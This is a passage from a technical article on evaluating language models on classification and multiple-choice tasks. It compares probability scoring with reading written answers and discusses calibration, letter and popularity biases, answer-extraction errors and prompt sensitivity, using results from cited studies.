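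The content-free input also has to be neutral. If "N/A" gave 0.012 and 0.008 in the example instead of 0.020 and 0.005, the corrected scores would be 0.83 and 0.75, and the review would stay positive. When Zhao and colleagues tried nine content-free inputs on zero-shot AG News, accuracy ranged from 57.3% to 66.5%. All nine beat the uncalibrated 48.5%, but the choice of input is another undocumented setting that can change accuracy, here by up to 9 points.

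On tasks that compare two texts, the dummy input can suggest an answer. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a template for judging whether a sentence answers a question. When both gaps are filled with "N/A", the two texts match, so the model leans toward "entailment". Calibration corrects for this as if it were a general bias, which lowers the probability of "entailment" on every real item.

Batch calibration averages over real items instead of dummy inputs. But if nine reviews in ten are positive, the average score for "positive" is high partly because most of the reviews are positive, and subtracting the average removes some of that information. The subtraction also makes an item's label depend on which other items are in the batch.

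### Synonyms

A person answering a multiple-choice question picks among the listed options, but a model that scores an option's text without the alternatives in its prompt spreads its probability over every possible string. Holtzman and colleagues give the example of a question about what a man should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but the model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list. A wrong but common word such as "puddle" can then score higher than the right answer.

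They call this surface form competition. It can give even near-identical answers very different probabilities. GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 as the reason a bar closed, and "it was 3:30 AM" about −20, which makes the first about 55 times more probable. Sentiment labels have the same problem, since "positive" shares its probability with "good", "great" and many other words.

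Holtzman and colleagues' remedy is the ratio, with the last words of the prompt as *x*₀ ("because" in the bar example). "Whirlpool bath" is rare with or without the question, so the division cancels its rarity. For single-token labels, this is the same arithmetic as contextual calibration, except that Zhao and colleagues use the whole template with a dummy item as the baseline. The ratio assumes that an option's synonyms take the same share of its probability after the full prompt as after *x*₀.

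The ratio scored best or tied for best on 10 of the 16 sets with the largest GPT-3, and on more with some smaller versions. The evidence that synonyms are the reason is weaker. To test this, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in COPA, a test of cause and effect. Instead of comparing two endings to "The bar closed because", they compared the probability of the same ending, "the bar closed", after two beginnings, "It was crowded so" and "It was 3 AM so". The scored text is then the same for both options, so its synonyms can't affect the choice. If competition from synonyms had been lowering the plain sum's accuracy, reversing the questions should have raised it. Across eight models, accuracy rose on four, stayed the same on one and fell on three, including the largest GPT-3 (from 85.2% to 83.6%). The reversed questions read less naturally, which may have hidden some of the gain.

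The ratio lowers accuracy when an option's plausibility on its own is useful evidence. Another language model generated HellaSwag's wrong endings, and many of them are odd on their own. Without the passage, GPT-3 picked the right ending 43.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The ratio divides this information out, which probably explains its poor result on HellaSwag in the table above. ARC Easy seems to be similar, since many of its correct answers are stock phrases.

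Accuracy still depends on the template after the correction. Across 15 sentiment templates, the ratio raised the largest GPT-3's average accuracy from 72.5% to 74.8%, but the standard deviation between templates fell only from 15.7 to 14.0 points. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the average rose by almost 9 points, and the standard deviation also rose, from 14.9 to 16.1.

### Option letters and positions

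Listing the options in the prompt avoids both problems, since the scored strings are all single letters and the model can see the alternatives. *PalmX 2025* (Alwajih, El Mekki and colleagues, 2025), a test of Arabic and Islamic culture, uses letter scoring so that answer length can't bias the result. But models also favor some letters over others.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on three benchmarks. On 1,000 MMLU questions with the correct answers spread evenly over four letters, Llama 30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. When they moved every correct answer to A, its MMLU accuracy rose from 53.1% to 68.2%, and when they moved every correct answer to D, it fell to 41.2%. GPT-3.5 preferred C, scoring 74.2% when every correct answer was there and 60.9% when every correct answer was at D.

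The preference could be for the letter or for the position in the list. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that B might come first, and also ran the questions without letters. For each letter or position, they calculated how often the model chose the correct answer when it appeared there. They used the standard deviation of these rates to measure the bias. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, it was 5.5 points normally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. They concluded that the letters are the main cause. The GPT-3.5 results fit this conclusion well, but removing the letters also means that the evaluator scores a whole answer instead of a letter. For two Llama 2 models, the bias grew slightly on two of the benchmarks when the letters were removed.

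In text classification, if an evaluator always lists "positive" as A and "negative" as B, a model's bias toward A becomes a bias toward labeling reviews positive. Reordering the labels for each item spreads the errors over the classes but doesn't prevent them.

A direct remedy is to run each item with its options in several orders and average the probabilities by option. With four options, it takes four runs to place every option at every letter once. PriDe, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, needs these runs for only a small sample. It assumes that the observed probability of a letter is proportional to the model's preference for the letter times its belief in the option at that letter:

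*p*(letter *i*) ∝ preference(letter *i*) × belief(option at *i*).

Over a full rotation, every option appears once at every letter. If the evaluator averages each letter's log probabilities over the rotation, the options' content contributes the same amount to every letter, so any differences between the averages reflect the model's bias toward particular letters.

Suppose a two-option prompt with "positive" at A gives A 0.60 and B 0.40. After the swap, with "negative" at A, the model gives A 0.75 and B 0.25. It picks A both times, so its answer changes from "positive" to "negative". The model's preference for each letter can be estimated by the geometric mean of that letter's two probabilities, which is √(0.60 × 0.75) = 0.67 for A and √(0.40 × 0.25) = 0.32 for B, or 0.68 and 0.32 after rescaling. Dividing the first run by these preferences gives 0.60/0.68 = 0.88 for "positive" and 0.40/0.32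 = 1.25 for "negative", so its answer becomes "negative". The second run's answer is still "negative" after the same correction.

PriDe averages the estimated preferences over the sample and uses the average to correct the predictions for all other items, which need only one run each. With four options and a 5% sample, this takes 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15 runs per item. Unlike batch calibration, PriDe doesn't need the classes to be equally common, because rotating the options cancels the effect of their content within each item.

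PriDe assumes that the order of the options does not affect the probabilities the model would give the answers without its letter preference, and that this preference is similar across items. Zheng and colleagues found that preferences estimated on one subject area usually worked on others, but accuracy could drop slightly when the areas were very different. Most of the answers that PriDe changed were low-confidence predictions, and more changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

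Newer models still have this bias, but less of it. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li et al., 2026) repeated the answer-moving test on MMLU, using the letters models wrote instead of their probabilities. When the models answered directly, the gap between the best and worst position was 3.6 points for GPT-5.2, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 12.1 for Qwen3 235B. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the gaps for the DeepSeek and Qwen models to 1.5 and 2.7 points but left GPT-5.2 at 3.6. In Chinese, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even with step-by-step reasoning. Models trained to reason at length before answering had almost none of this bias, but such reasoning takes far more computation than reading one probability.

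### Popular answers

In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (August 2026), Abdallah, Ali and colleagues described models' preference for famous names. They measured popularity by Wikipedia page views and built several versions of the same questions, changing only the wrong options. Every wrong option is more popular than the correct one in the "popular trap" version and less popular in the reverse version. They scored 22 open models by letter probability.

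Their main result is a correlation of −0.89 between choosing a popular option and being right, for DeepSeek-V2-Lite in the trap. Much of this correlation follows from the trap's design, in which the correct option is always the least popular. Every error is therefore a choice of a more popular option, even if the model guesses at random. The design also explains their finding that almost all errors in the trap went to a more popular option.

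Accuracy is a better test, but the evidence is mixed. On questions from one dataset, four open models scored slightly higher in the trap than in the reverse version (Llama 3 8B, for example, scored 45.5% against 44.9%). Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous names are easy to rule out because they are irrelevant to the question. The larger commercial models did worse in the trap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 58.7%, against 67.3% in the reverse version, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.4% against 64.6%. With 874 questions, chance is unlikely to explain gaps of 9 points. Popular wrong answers therefore seem to mislead strong models, although Abdallah and colleagues had to score these models on the letters they wrote rather than on their probabilities.

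Their correction, PopDebias, multiplies each option's probability by a weight that falls with popularity:

weight = 1 − *b* × (popularity / highest popularity among the options).

In one of their questions, the correct answer is Marie de' Medici (popularity 0.356) and one wrong answer is Marguerite of Valois (popularity 1.00). DeepSeek-V2-Lite gave Marguerite a probability of 0.276. If it had given Marie 0.25 and *b* were 0.5, the weighted values would be 0.276 × 0.5 = 0.14 for Marguerite and 0.25 × 0.82 = 0.21 for Marie, and the choice would change to the correct answer.

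A small regression model estimates *b* for each item after training on labeled questions, by default 10% of the data, so the corrected score is no longer strictly zero-shot. PopDebias raised Falcon 7B's accuracy from 26.5% to 76.2% in the trap. But a program that always picked the least popular option would score 100% there without reading the question, so such a gain is weak evidence of what the model knows. The correction can also lower accuracy where the famous answer is usually right and the regression overestimates *b*, although accuracy in the reverse version rose by about 2 points on average.

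PriDe changed accuracy in the trap by at most 1.5 points on the four models that Abdallah and colleagues compared. It removes a model's preference for certain letters, but a preference for a famous name remains whichever letter the name is assigned. Evaluators can't assume that correcting one bias removes the others.

### Corrected and uncorrected scores

The plain rule picks the label that is most probable after the text, while the ratio picks the label whose probability the text raised by the largest factor. A model can do well under one and badly under the other. The corrected values aren't ordinary probabilities, since the ratio can exceed 1 (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026, *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*).

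Comparing one model's calibrated score with another's uncalibrated score can reverse their order. In Zhao and colleagues' zero-shot test on AG News, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 63.2% with calibration, and the 175-billion-parameter version scored 43.9% without it. On these two figures alone, the smaller model is ahead by 19 points. The larger model leads by 11 points, 73.9% to 63.2%, when both are calibrated, and the two are within 1 point of each other when neither is.

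The gain from calibration depends on how biased the prompt was, so subtracting a typical gain from the corrected score wouldn't repair the comparison. Holtzman and colleagues also ran the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on AG News and got 75.4% with no correction, more than Zhao and colleagues got with one. Applying the ratio then lowered the score slightly. This is probably because the two groups used different prompts. The difference in prompts also weakens Holtzman and colleagues' comparison of the ratio with contextual calibration, since they copied the calibrated scores from Zhao and colleagues instead of running that method on their own prompts.

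### Models that return only text

All these rules need the probability of every label, which many commercial models don't provide. OpenAI's interface gave Zhao and colleagues output probabilities for GPT-3 in 2021, but in 2023 Zheng and colleagues could get only text from GPT-3.5. To apply PriDe, they generated 100 answers to each prompt and used the share of each letter as its probability. This method is expensive and imprecise. For a letter with a true probability of 0.5, the standard error from 100 draws is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 0.05, and a label with a probability of 0.001 will usually not appear.

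Most evaluators instead score open models by probability and closed models by their written answers, though a model's written answer may differ from its most probable label. Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026), in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, did this with 1,500 new questions in graduate-level mathematics. For open models, they compared the length-normalized log-probabilities of the answer texts. They told closed models to write the option number inside a tag and counted any other format as wrong. One results table lists the best open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, at 89.4%, GPT-5 at 90.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 90.9%.

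The open models in that table could have lost points to length bias and the closed ones to formatting errors, so a gap of 1.5 points is very weak evidence of which model knows more mathematics. It is also unclear how the open models' scores were normalized, because Raimondi and colleagues give a formula that divides by the number of tokens but ran EleutherAI's harness, whose standard normalized score divides by the number of bytes.

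## What goes wrong when the label is read from the model's written answer?

Generation scoring works with any model, including those that return only text, and it tests what a user would see. But the evaluator needs a program to find the label in the answer, and when that program fails, the score looks the same as if the model had answered incorrectly.

### From prompt to label

The evaluator first chooses the decoding settings, usually greedy decoding because it should give the same answer every time. In practice, the answer sometimes changes. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated greedy runs on identical prompts and found that answers switched between right and wrong in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. They attribute this to the software that runs the models.

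A limit on output length can also cut off an answer before the label appears. Five tokens are enough for "positive" but not for "Based on the tone of this review, I would call it positive." The prompt usually also requests an output format, such as a single word or a JSON object (a text format with named fields that programs can read easily), but models don't always follow it.

A program then extracts the label. The simplest method is string matching, which checks whether the answer equals or contains a label. The "contains" check finds "positive" in "This is not a positive review". Pattern matching is more selective because it looks for a label in a typical phrase such as "the answer is", but it can also fail. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has up to ten options, lettered A to J. According to *ABCD* (2026), its standard code tries two patterns and, if both fail, takes the last capital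 letter from A to J that stands alone. If a model writes "I can't tell", the code therefore records "I", the ninth option, as its answer.

A second language model can also extract the label. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) runs five patterns, then has GPT-4o mini read every response and gives the model's reading priority. The priority matters because the first pattern, as printed, accepts any letter after "answer" and a space, so it extracts "i" from "The answer is B". In *MEENA (PersianMMMU)* (2025), a set of Persian school exams, patterns found no answer in about half of the responses, and a second model had to read those.

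Finally, the evaluator decides what to do with refusals, answers that name two labels, and answers that name none.

### Unreadable answers

Suppose a model labels 100 reviews. The scoring program marks 70 answers right and 15 wrong, and can't extract a label from the other 15. A person reading those 15 would accept 12 as right.

| Treatment of the 15 | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 70 / 100 | 70% |
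| Replace with a random guess between two labels | (70 + 7.5) / 100 | 77.5% on average |
| Leave out | 70 / 85 | 82.4% |
| Read by hand | (70 + 12) / 100 | 82% |

Leaving out the unreadable answers gives a score close to the hand-read one only because the model happened to be about as accurate on them (80%) as on the others. If a person accepted only 3 of the 15, the hand-read score would be 73%, but leaving them out would still give 82.4%. An evaluator who can't read them by hand can at least report that the score lies between 70% and 85%.

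In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests knowledge of early-grade literacy, the program could read only 97 of the 137 English multiple-choice answers from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. Of those, 52 were right, which gives a score of 53.6%. Claude Sonnet 5 then read the other 40 and found 15 more right answers, which brought the score to 48.9%. Leaving out the unreadable answers had therefore overstated this model's accuracy. Counting all 40 as wrong would have given 38.0%. About 90% of the models tested never needed this second reading.

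Models also differ in how many unreadable answers they produce, which affects comparisons. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) computes its metrics only on readable outputs, and GPT 5.1 produced 626 of these while Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 554. The difference of 72 outputs is 11.5% of 626, so it could account for a gap of several points between the two models. Even two metrics for the same model can cover different items. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), which tests whether models can judge if formal mathematics matches its intended meaning, leaves failed outputs out of F1 but keeps them in the denominator of accuracy.

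*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often pattern extraction failed, in percent of answers:

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 94.1 | 69.9 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 1.2 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 21.8 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 2.6 | 16.1 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 0.9 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.1 | 1.3 |

If unreadable answers count as wrong, the 3-billion-parameter Llama can't score above 52.6% on MMLU-Pro, even if all its readable answers are correct. For a Gemma model of similar size, unreadable answers barely lower the maximum possible score.

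### Reading errors

The program can also extract the wrong label. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, annotated 2,070 answers that five chat models gave to opinion-survey questions, then tested automatic extraction methods against the annotations. String matching was right 55% of the time. Mistral 7B, prompted to extract the answer, was right 35% of the time without examples and 72% with four. After fine-tuning on 80 annotated answers, it reached 96%. The gap between 55% and 96% comes entirely from the choice of extractor. Extracting sentiment labels should be easier, because survey questions provoke many refusals and hedged answers.

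Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared pattern matching, first-token probabilities and extraction by a second model with human readings of answers to multiple-choice tests. The choice of method could change accuracy on the same benchmark by more than ten points. Extraction by a second model also failed to flag answers that contradicted themselves. If a model argues for B and then ends with "so the answer is C", an extractor may return C, while a person may call the answer invalid.

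A second model can also return unusable output. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that models used as judges sometimes returned broken JSON, repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, or refused. Some returned valid JSON with empty fields, which is harder to notice.

Formatting can cause large errors. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026) traces a 76-point accuracy gap in labeling security logs to a mismatch between the field name the model wrote and the one the parser (the extraction program) searched for. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports that a strict parser could use only 3 of 20 JSON answers from Llama 3.1 8B, while a more lenient parser could use all 20.

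Changing the prompt can change the format of the answer as well as the label. *More Than Just Style* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 1,009 items with a neutral prompt and with prompts for two personality types, each asking for a single label. The model answered with only a label 580 times under the neutral prompt, 819 times under one personality prompt and 77 times under the other. The remaining 932 answers under that last prompt all began with a valid label, "UNCERTAIN", followed by an explanation. A parser that accepted only bare labels would have discarded these answers, and the model would have appeared extremely sensitive to the prompt.

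### Right answers in other words

If the model writes "favorable" when the listed label is "positive", exact matching marks the answer wrong. Holtzman and colleagues showed that probability scoring has a similar fault, because it scores only the wording that the benchmark uses.

Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, tested this by training one set of models on English web text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text, so both sets should know the same things. On ARC Easy, the 1-billion-parameter English model led by 5.3 points with summed log-probabilities and by 8.0 points with per-token averages. When the models wrote their answers instead, the two scored 33.1% and 33.2%. This suggests that the scoring rule produced the lead, although exact matching missed so many right answers from both models that it could have hidden a real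 difference.

Their method, ParaEval, scores option *i* by the most probable of several wordings:

*s*ᵢ = max over *j* of log *p*(wording *j* of option *i* | question).

In ParaEval, another model writes up to five alternatives for every option, right or wrong, and the program deletes any wording that appears under two options. With five solved examples in each model's own language, the ARC Easy gap was 2.3 points under the plain sum and 0.3 under ParaEval. For the 3-billion-parameter models on MMLU, the gap fell from 3.8 points to 0.5.

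ParaEval can lower scores as well as raise them. The small English model fell from 44.4% to 41.3% on HellaSwag, probably because awkward wording had made some wrong endings easy to reject. Rewording only the correct answers raised accuracy on ARC Easy by about 8 points, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maximum over several wordings can't be lower than the original score. Extra wordings for the right answer alone therefore can't lower accuracy.

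Janeiro and colleagues extended the list of strings that count as correct for written answers. The English lead on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, shrank from 6.1 to 4.4 points for the smallest models and from 6.1 to 2.2 for the largest. They also switched from no solved examples to five, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the longer lists.

### When the most probable label isn't the written one

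Under greedy decoding, if the first token a model writes is a label, probability scoring over single-token labels will pick the same label. In *MORABLES*, a test of matching fables to morals, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) report that the two methods gave equivalent results. The methods give different results when the answer starts with something else, such as "Sure" or a refusal.

In 2024 this happened often. Wang and colleagues asked six chat models MMLU questions with an instruction to give only a single letter, and compared the most probable letter with the option chosen in the full answer:

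| Model | Disagreement | Accuracy, written | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The Mistral model's two scores are less than a point apart, but the two rules chose different options on 15% of questions. Refusals also had a large effect. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so all its written answers failed, while probability scoring still returned a letter for each question. Someone building a content filter would want to know about those refusals, because the filter has to label offensive text.

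Newer models follow formats better, but probability scoring can still compare labels that the model isn't about to write. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) quoted a multiple-choice question in a prompt, then asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the options. On 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable next token was an answer letter, meaning the model was about to answer the quoted question first. The scoring rule still rescaled the tiny probabilities of the five numbers into a forecast. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance at separating readers who were right from readers who were wrong. Their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right case gets a higher forecast than a wrong one, was 0.49. Starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised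 it to 0.62.

They recommend checking the option mass, the total probability on the first tokens of the permitted answers, which requires no labeled data. A low option mass is a warning, but the probabilities can still be informative. In another of their tests, "True" and "False" together had a median probability below one in ten million, yet comparing their probabilities still predicted whether the model's own answer was right, with an AUC of 0.66 on MMLU and 0.86 on TriviaQA.

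Random draws add further disagreement. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, derived the least possible probability that a sampled answer differs from the choice made by probability scoring. For labels *y* with next-token probabilities *p*(*y*), it is

δ* = 1 − max *p*(*y*) / Σ *p*(*y*).

If "positive" has a probability of 0.012 and "negative" 0.008, then δ* = 1 − 0.012/0.020 = 0.4. Probability scoring always picks "positive", but 40% of the sampled labels would be "negative". The formula assumes that each label is one token, that the answer begins with a label, and that the software samples from the full distribution. Greedy decoding removes this source of disagreement.

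Their experiments tested whether six open models used the right pronoun for a person, using three datasets converted so that both rules could score them. The rules produced conflicting results on 20.2% of instances. The correlation between them was close to zero on one dataset and ranged from 0.40 to 0.76 on another. Some of the conflict comes from extraction, because the program checked only the first pronoun in the text, which could refer to somebody else, and counted text without pronouns as correct.

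Researchers disagree about whether written answers or probabilities give steadier results. Wang and colleagues shuffled the answer options and found that written answers were more consistent for five of six models. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written answers more robust to changes in the prompt. But in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues added personas to MMLU prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and found that accuracy varied more with written answers, with an average standard deviation of 2.0 points compared with 1.3 for probabilities. That difference is less than one question in each 100-question subject, and they generated the answers at a temperature of 0.1, which adds some randomness. The extractor also matters. Wang and colleagues used a trained classifier that could extract labels from chatty answers, whereas Seleznyov and colleagues, who found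 probabilities steadier, used exact matching, which counts every change of format as an error.

### Reasoning and forced formats

If a model reasons before it answers, the probability of a label depends on all the reasoning texts *r* it might write:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*r* | *x*) *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*), summed over *r*.

Comparing label probabilities immediately after the prompt leaves all of this out. If the evaluator has the model generate its reasoning first and then scores the labels, the result again depends on decoding settings and a length limit.

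Reasoning doesn't always raise the score. When Faghih and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode of six Qwen3 models, MMLU accuracy fell by 3.0 points on average. Measured across rewordings of each question, accuracy rose on 25% of questions and fell on 32%. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it rose on 20% and fell on 7%. Molfese and colleagues describe a trade-off between a strict format, which makes the answer easier to extract, and free text, which gives the model room to reason.

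A JSON response can hold the reasons in one field and the label in another. The order of the fields matters because models write from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the label can't improve it. Asking for JSON also introduces new kinds of failure. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) asked ten image-and-text models to describe scenes in JSON. Of 1,440 responses, 897 were valid, 269 needed automatic repair, 121 were unusable, 72 ran into the length limit and 81 were errors from the model provider's interface. In a separate check on Gemini 3 Flash, fixing how the software generated and routed the output raised the share of readable responses from 21% to 99%, and the score from 9% to 45%.

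An evaluator can also force a valid label by blocking every other token. When pattern matching finds no answer in the model's output, *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) adds "So the correct choice is" and lets the model pick only among the option letters. With greedy decoding, this selects the most probable letter, just as probability scoring does. Every item then gets a label, including those where the model had failed to give one.

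### Preference or delivery

Probability scoring measures which of the given labels a model prefers. Generation scoring, with unreadable answers counted as wrong, measures how often the model delivers a correct label that the program can use. It is a product of two rates:

score = share of readable answers × accuracy on readable answers.

In the example of 100 reviews, this is 0.85 × 0.824 = 0.70. The score rises if either rate improves, and the score alone doesn't show which one changed.

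Raimondi and colleagues prefer probabilities for benchmarks because they need no parser, involve no decoding choices and give repeatable results. These are good reasons for comparing what base models have learned, since a base model may give the right label the highest probability and never write it. They matter less to a company sorting customer emails with a chat model, because an unusable answer doesn't help the company, whatever probability the model gave the right label. Subramonian and colleagues recommend choosing the rule that matches the intended use. If the use isn't known in advance, an evaluator can publish both rates, so that a reader who plans to use a better parser can estimate how much it might gain.

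## Is prompt sensitivity a weakness of the models or a product of the tests?

Part of what looks like prompt sensitivity is only a change in answer format, so a better parser can make a score steadier as well as higher. Researchers disagree about how much of the reported sensitivity arises this way. Some attribute most of it to crude scoring or vague prompts, while others trace it to the computation inside the model.

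### Reading the answers with a second model

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that prompt sensitivity is a product of the tests. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. Four were open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They scored the models in two ways on five of the benchmarks. The conventional method compared option probabilities on the three multiple-choice benchmarks and used matching rules on the other two. In the alternative method, Gemini 2.0 Flash received the question, the correct answer and the model's written response, and judged whether the response matched the correct answer.

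On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, Gemma 2 9B scored between 25% and 90% when its answers were scored by probability, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. When the judge read its written answers, it averaged 90.3% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which must be a misprint because 12 scores with that deviation can't lie more than about 2.5 points apart.) Older models showed the same pattern. With the judge, Llama 2 7B Chat's standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, and its average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 55.9%.

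The models' rankings also became more consistent across templates. The average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order under every template, rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models on ARC-Challenge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50.

On the multiple-choice tests, this comparison changes both the scoring rule and the reader, and the templates suit one rule much better than the other. Five of the 12 templates tell the model to put its choice inside a phrase such as "The answer is". A model that follows this instruction won't begin with an option, so probability scoring compares labels that the model isn't about to write. Four other templates number the options instead of lettering them. Much of the 28-point deviation therefore probably comes from using probability scoring with templates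 that weren't written for it. This is a fault of the test, which evaluators can avoid by ending the prompt where the label belongs.

A judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues used rules that simplify expressions and check whether two are equivalent. Those scores were about as steady as the judge's.

### Errors of the judge

A bad judge can make a model look more stable than it is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by two rates: *q*₁, the share of right answers it accepts, and *q*₀, the share of wrong answers it rejects. The expected score is then

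judged score = (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1) × true accuracy + (1 − *q*₀).

With *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.7, true accuracies of 80% and 60% under two prompts become judged scores of 78% and 66%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. A judge that accepted every answer would remove the gap.

This can't explain the result for Gemma. Only a judge that could barely tell right answers from wrong ones would shrink a deviation from 28 points to 0.5, and Hua and colleagues found that theirs mostly agreed with people. Three students each marked the same 3,600 answers from two of the models, covering 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The kappa between the judge and the students' majority verdict was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.98 on ARC-Challenge but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, which has free-text answers about stories. The students also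 often disagreed with one another on NarrativeQA.

Judges can also add variation, because they are language models with prompts of their own. On ARC-Challenge, the deviation in Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores across templates was 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o mini judged them. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares base, short and long variants of a judging setup. DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy as a judge fell from 99.6% in the base variant to 82.3% in the long one, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 98% or above. Good judges seem to differ little on short factual answers. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 98.2% of 4,160 responses, though two judges can make the same mistakes.

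The students' marks also show some sensitivity that isn't visible in the steady averages. On 27% of the questions overall and 48% of those in GPQA Diamond, the answer was marked right under some of the 12 templates and wrong under others. But the agreement statistics imply that two randomly chosen templates gave different verdicts on at most 9% of questions overall and 16% on GPQA Diamond.

### Vague prompts

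A prompt is underspecified if it leaves out something the model needs, such as the task, the permitted labels or a rule for borderline cases. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) treats failures on vague or implicit requests as a broader problem than sensitivity to equivalent wordings. It is easy to confuse the two in studies that use terse prompts.

Pecher and colleagues tested how much underspecification matters by comparing their ten terse prompts with their ten instructive ones on SST-2, AG News and MMLU. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 2 13B. Some results for the base models under probability scoring are below, as average accuracy in percent with the standard deviation across prompts in parentheses.

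| Base model and dataset | Terse prompts | Instructive prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SST-2 | 69.2 (7.3) | 85.4 (4.3) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 43.6 (14.4) | 57.0 (0.6) |
| Llama 2 13B, MMLU | 37.6 (12.3) | 41.6 (2.2) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SST-2 | 82.6 (5.1) | 77.6 (11.9) |
| Llama 2 13B, AG News | 60.5 (7.6) | 49.4 (3.8) |

MMLU fits the explanation best. Among the terse prompts for Llama 3.1, those that gave the answer letters an above-average probability scored 52.7%, while the others scored 22.4%, which is no better than guessing. The overall average implies that three of the ten prompts were in the weaker group, in which case the gap between the groups accounts for about 93% of the variance across prompts. One of the terse templates is only "Here is a question with several possible answers:" followed by the question, so a single letter would be an unlikely continuation.

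On SST-2, the instructions helped Llama 3.1 and cut its variance across prompts by about two thirds. But they lowered the average accuracy of Llama 3.2 and more than doubled its standard deviation.

On AG News, the instructive prompts did worse than the terse ones with all three base models. For Llama 3.1 they averaged 62.9%, while even the weaker group of terse prompts averaged 65.9%. The terse prompts did better even though they gave the labels tiny probabilities, down to an average of 0.00001 for one label with Llama 2. This is hard to reconcile with Pecher and colleagues' argument that choosing between such small numbers is close to random. Llama 2 still got 60.5% right on this four-class task, where guessing would get about 25%. Guo and colleagues also found that tiny probabilities can be informative, in their case for "True" and "False". Across prompts, label probability correlated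 with accuracy at 0.76 for Llama 3.1 but only 0.34 for Llama 2.

The instructive prompts also resemble one another more than the terse ones. On SST-2, all ten instructive prompts share one layout and name the same two labels, whereas the terse ones end with phrases as different as "the film was" and "my emotional stance is". Ten similar prompts would tend to get similar scores even if the instructions had no effect, so the lower deviations make clear instructions look more effective than they are.

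Pecher and colleagues also recommend adding solved examples, which clearly helped many of the terse prompts. The evidence for combining examples with instructions is weaker. On SST-2 and AG News, the instructive prompts' average label probabilities are almost the same with and without examples, so those prompts probably never included the examples.

### Does the model have the answer anyway?

If a vague prompt interferes only with the output, the model should still separate the classes internally. To check this, Pecher and colleagues trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the correct label from each layer's hidden states, the vectors that the layer passes to the next. In the middle layers, the probes reached high accuracy with both kinds of prompt.

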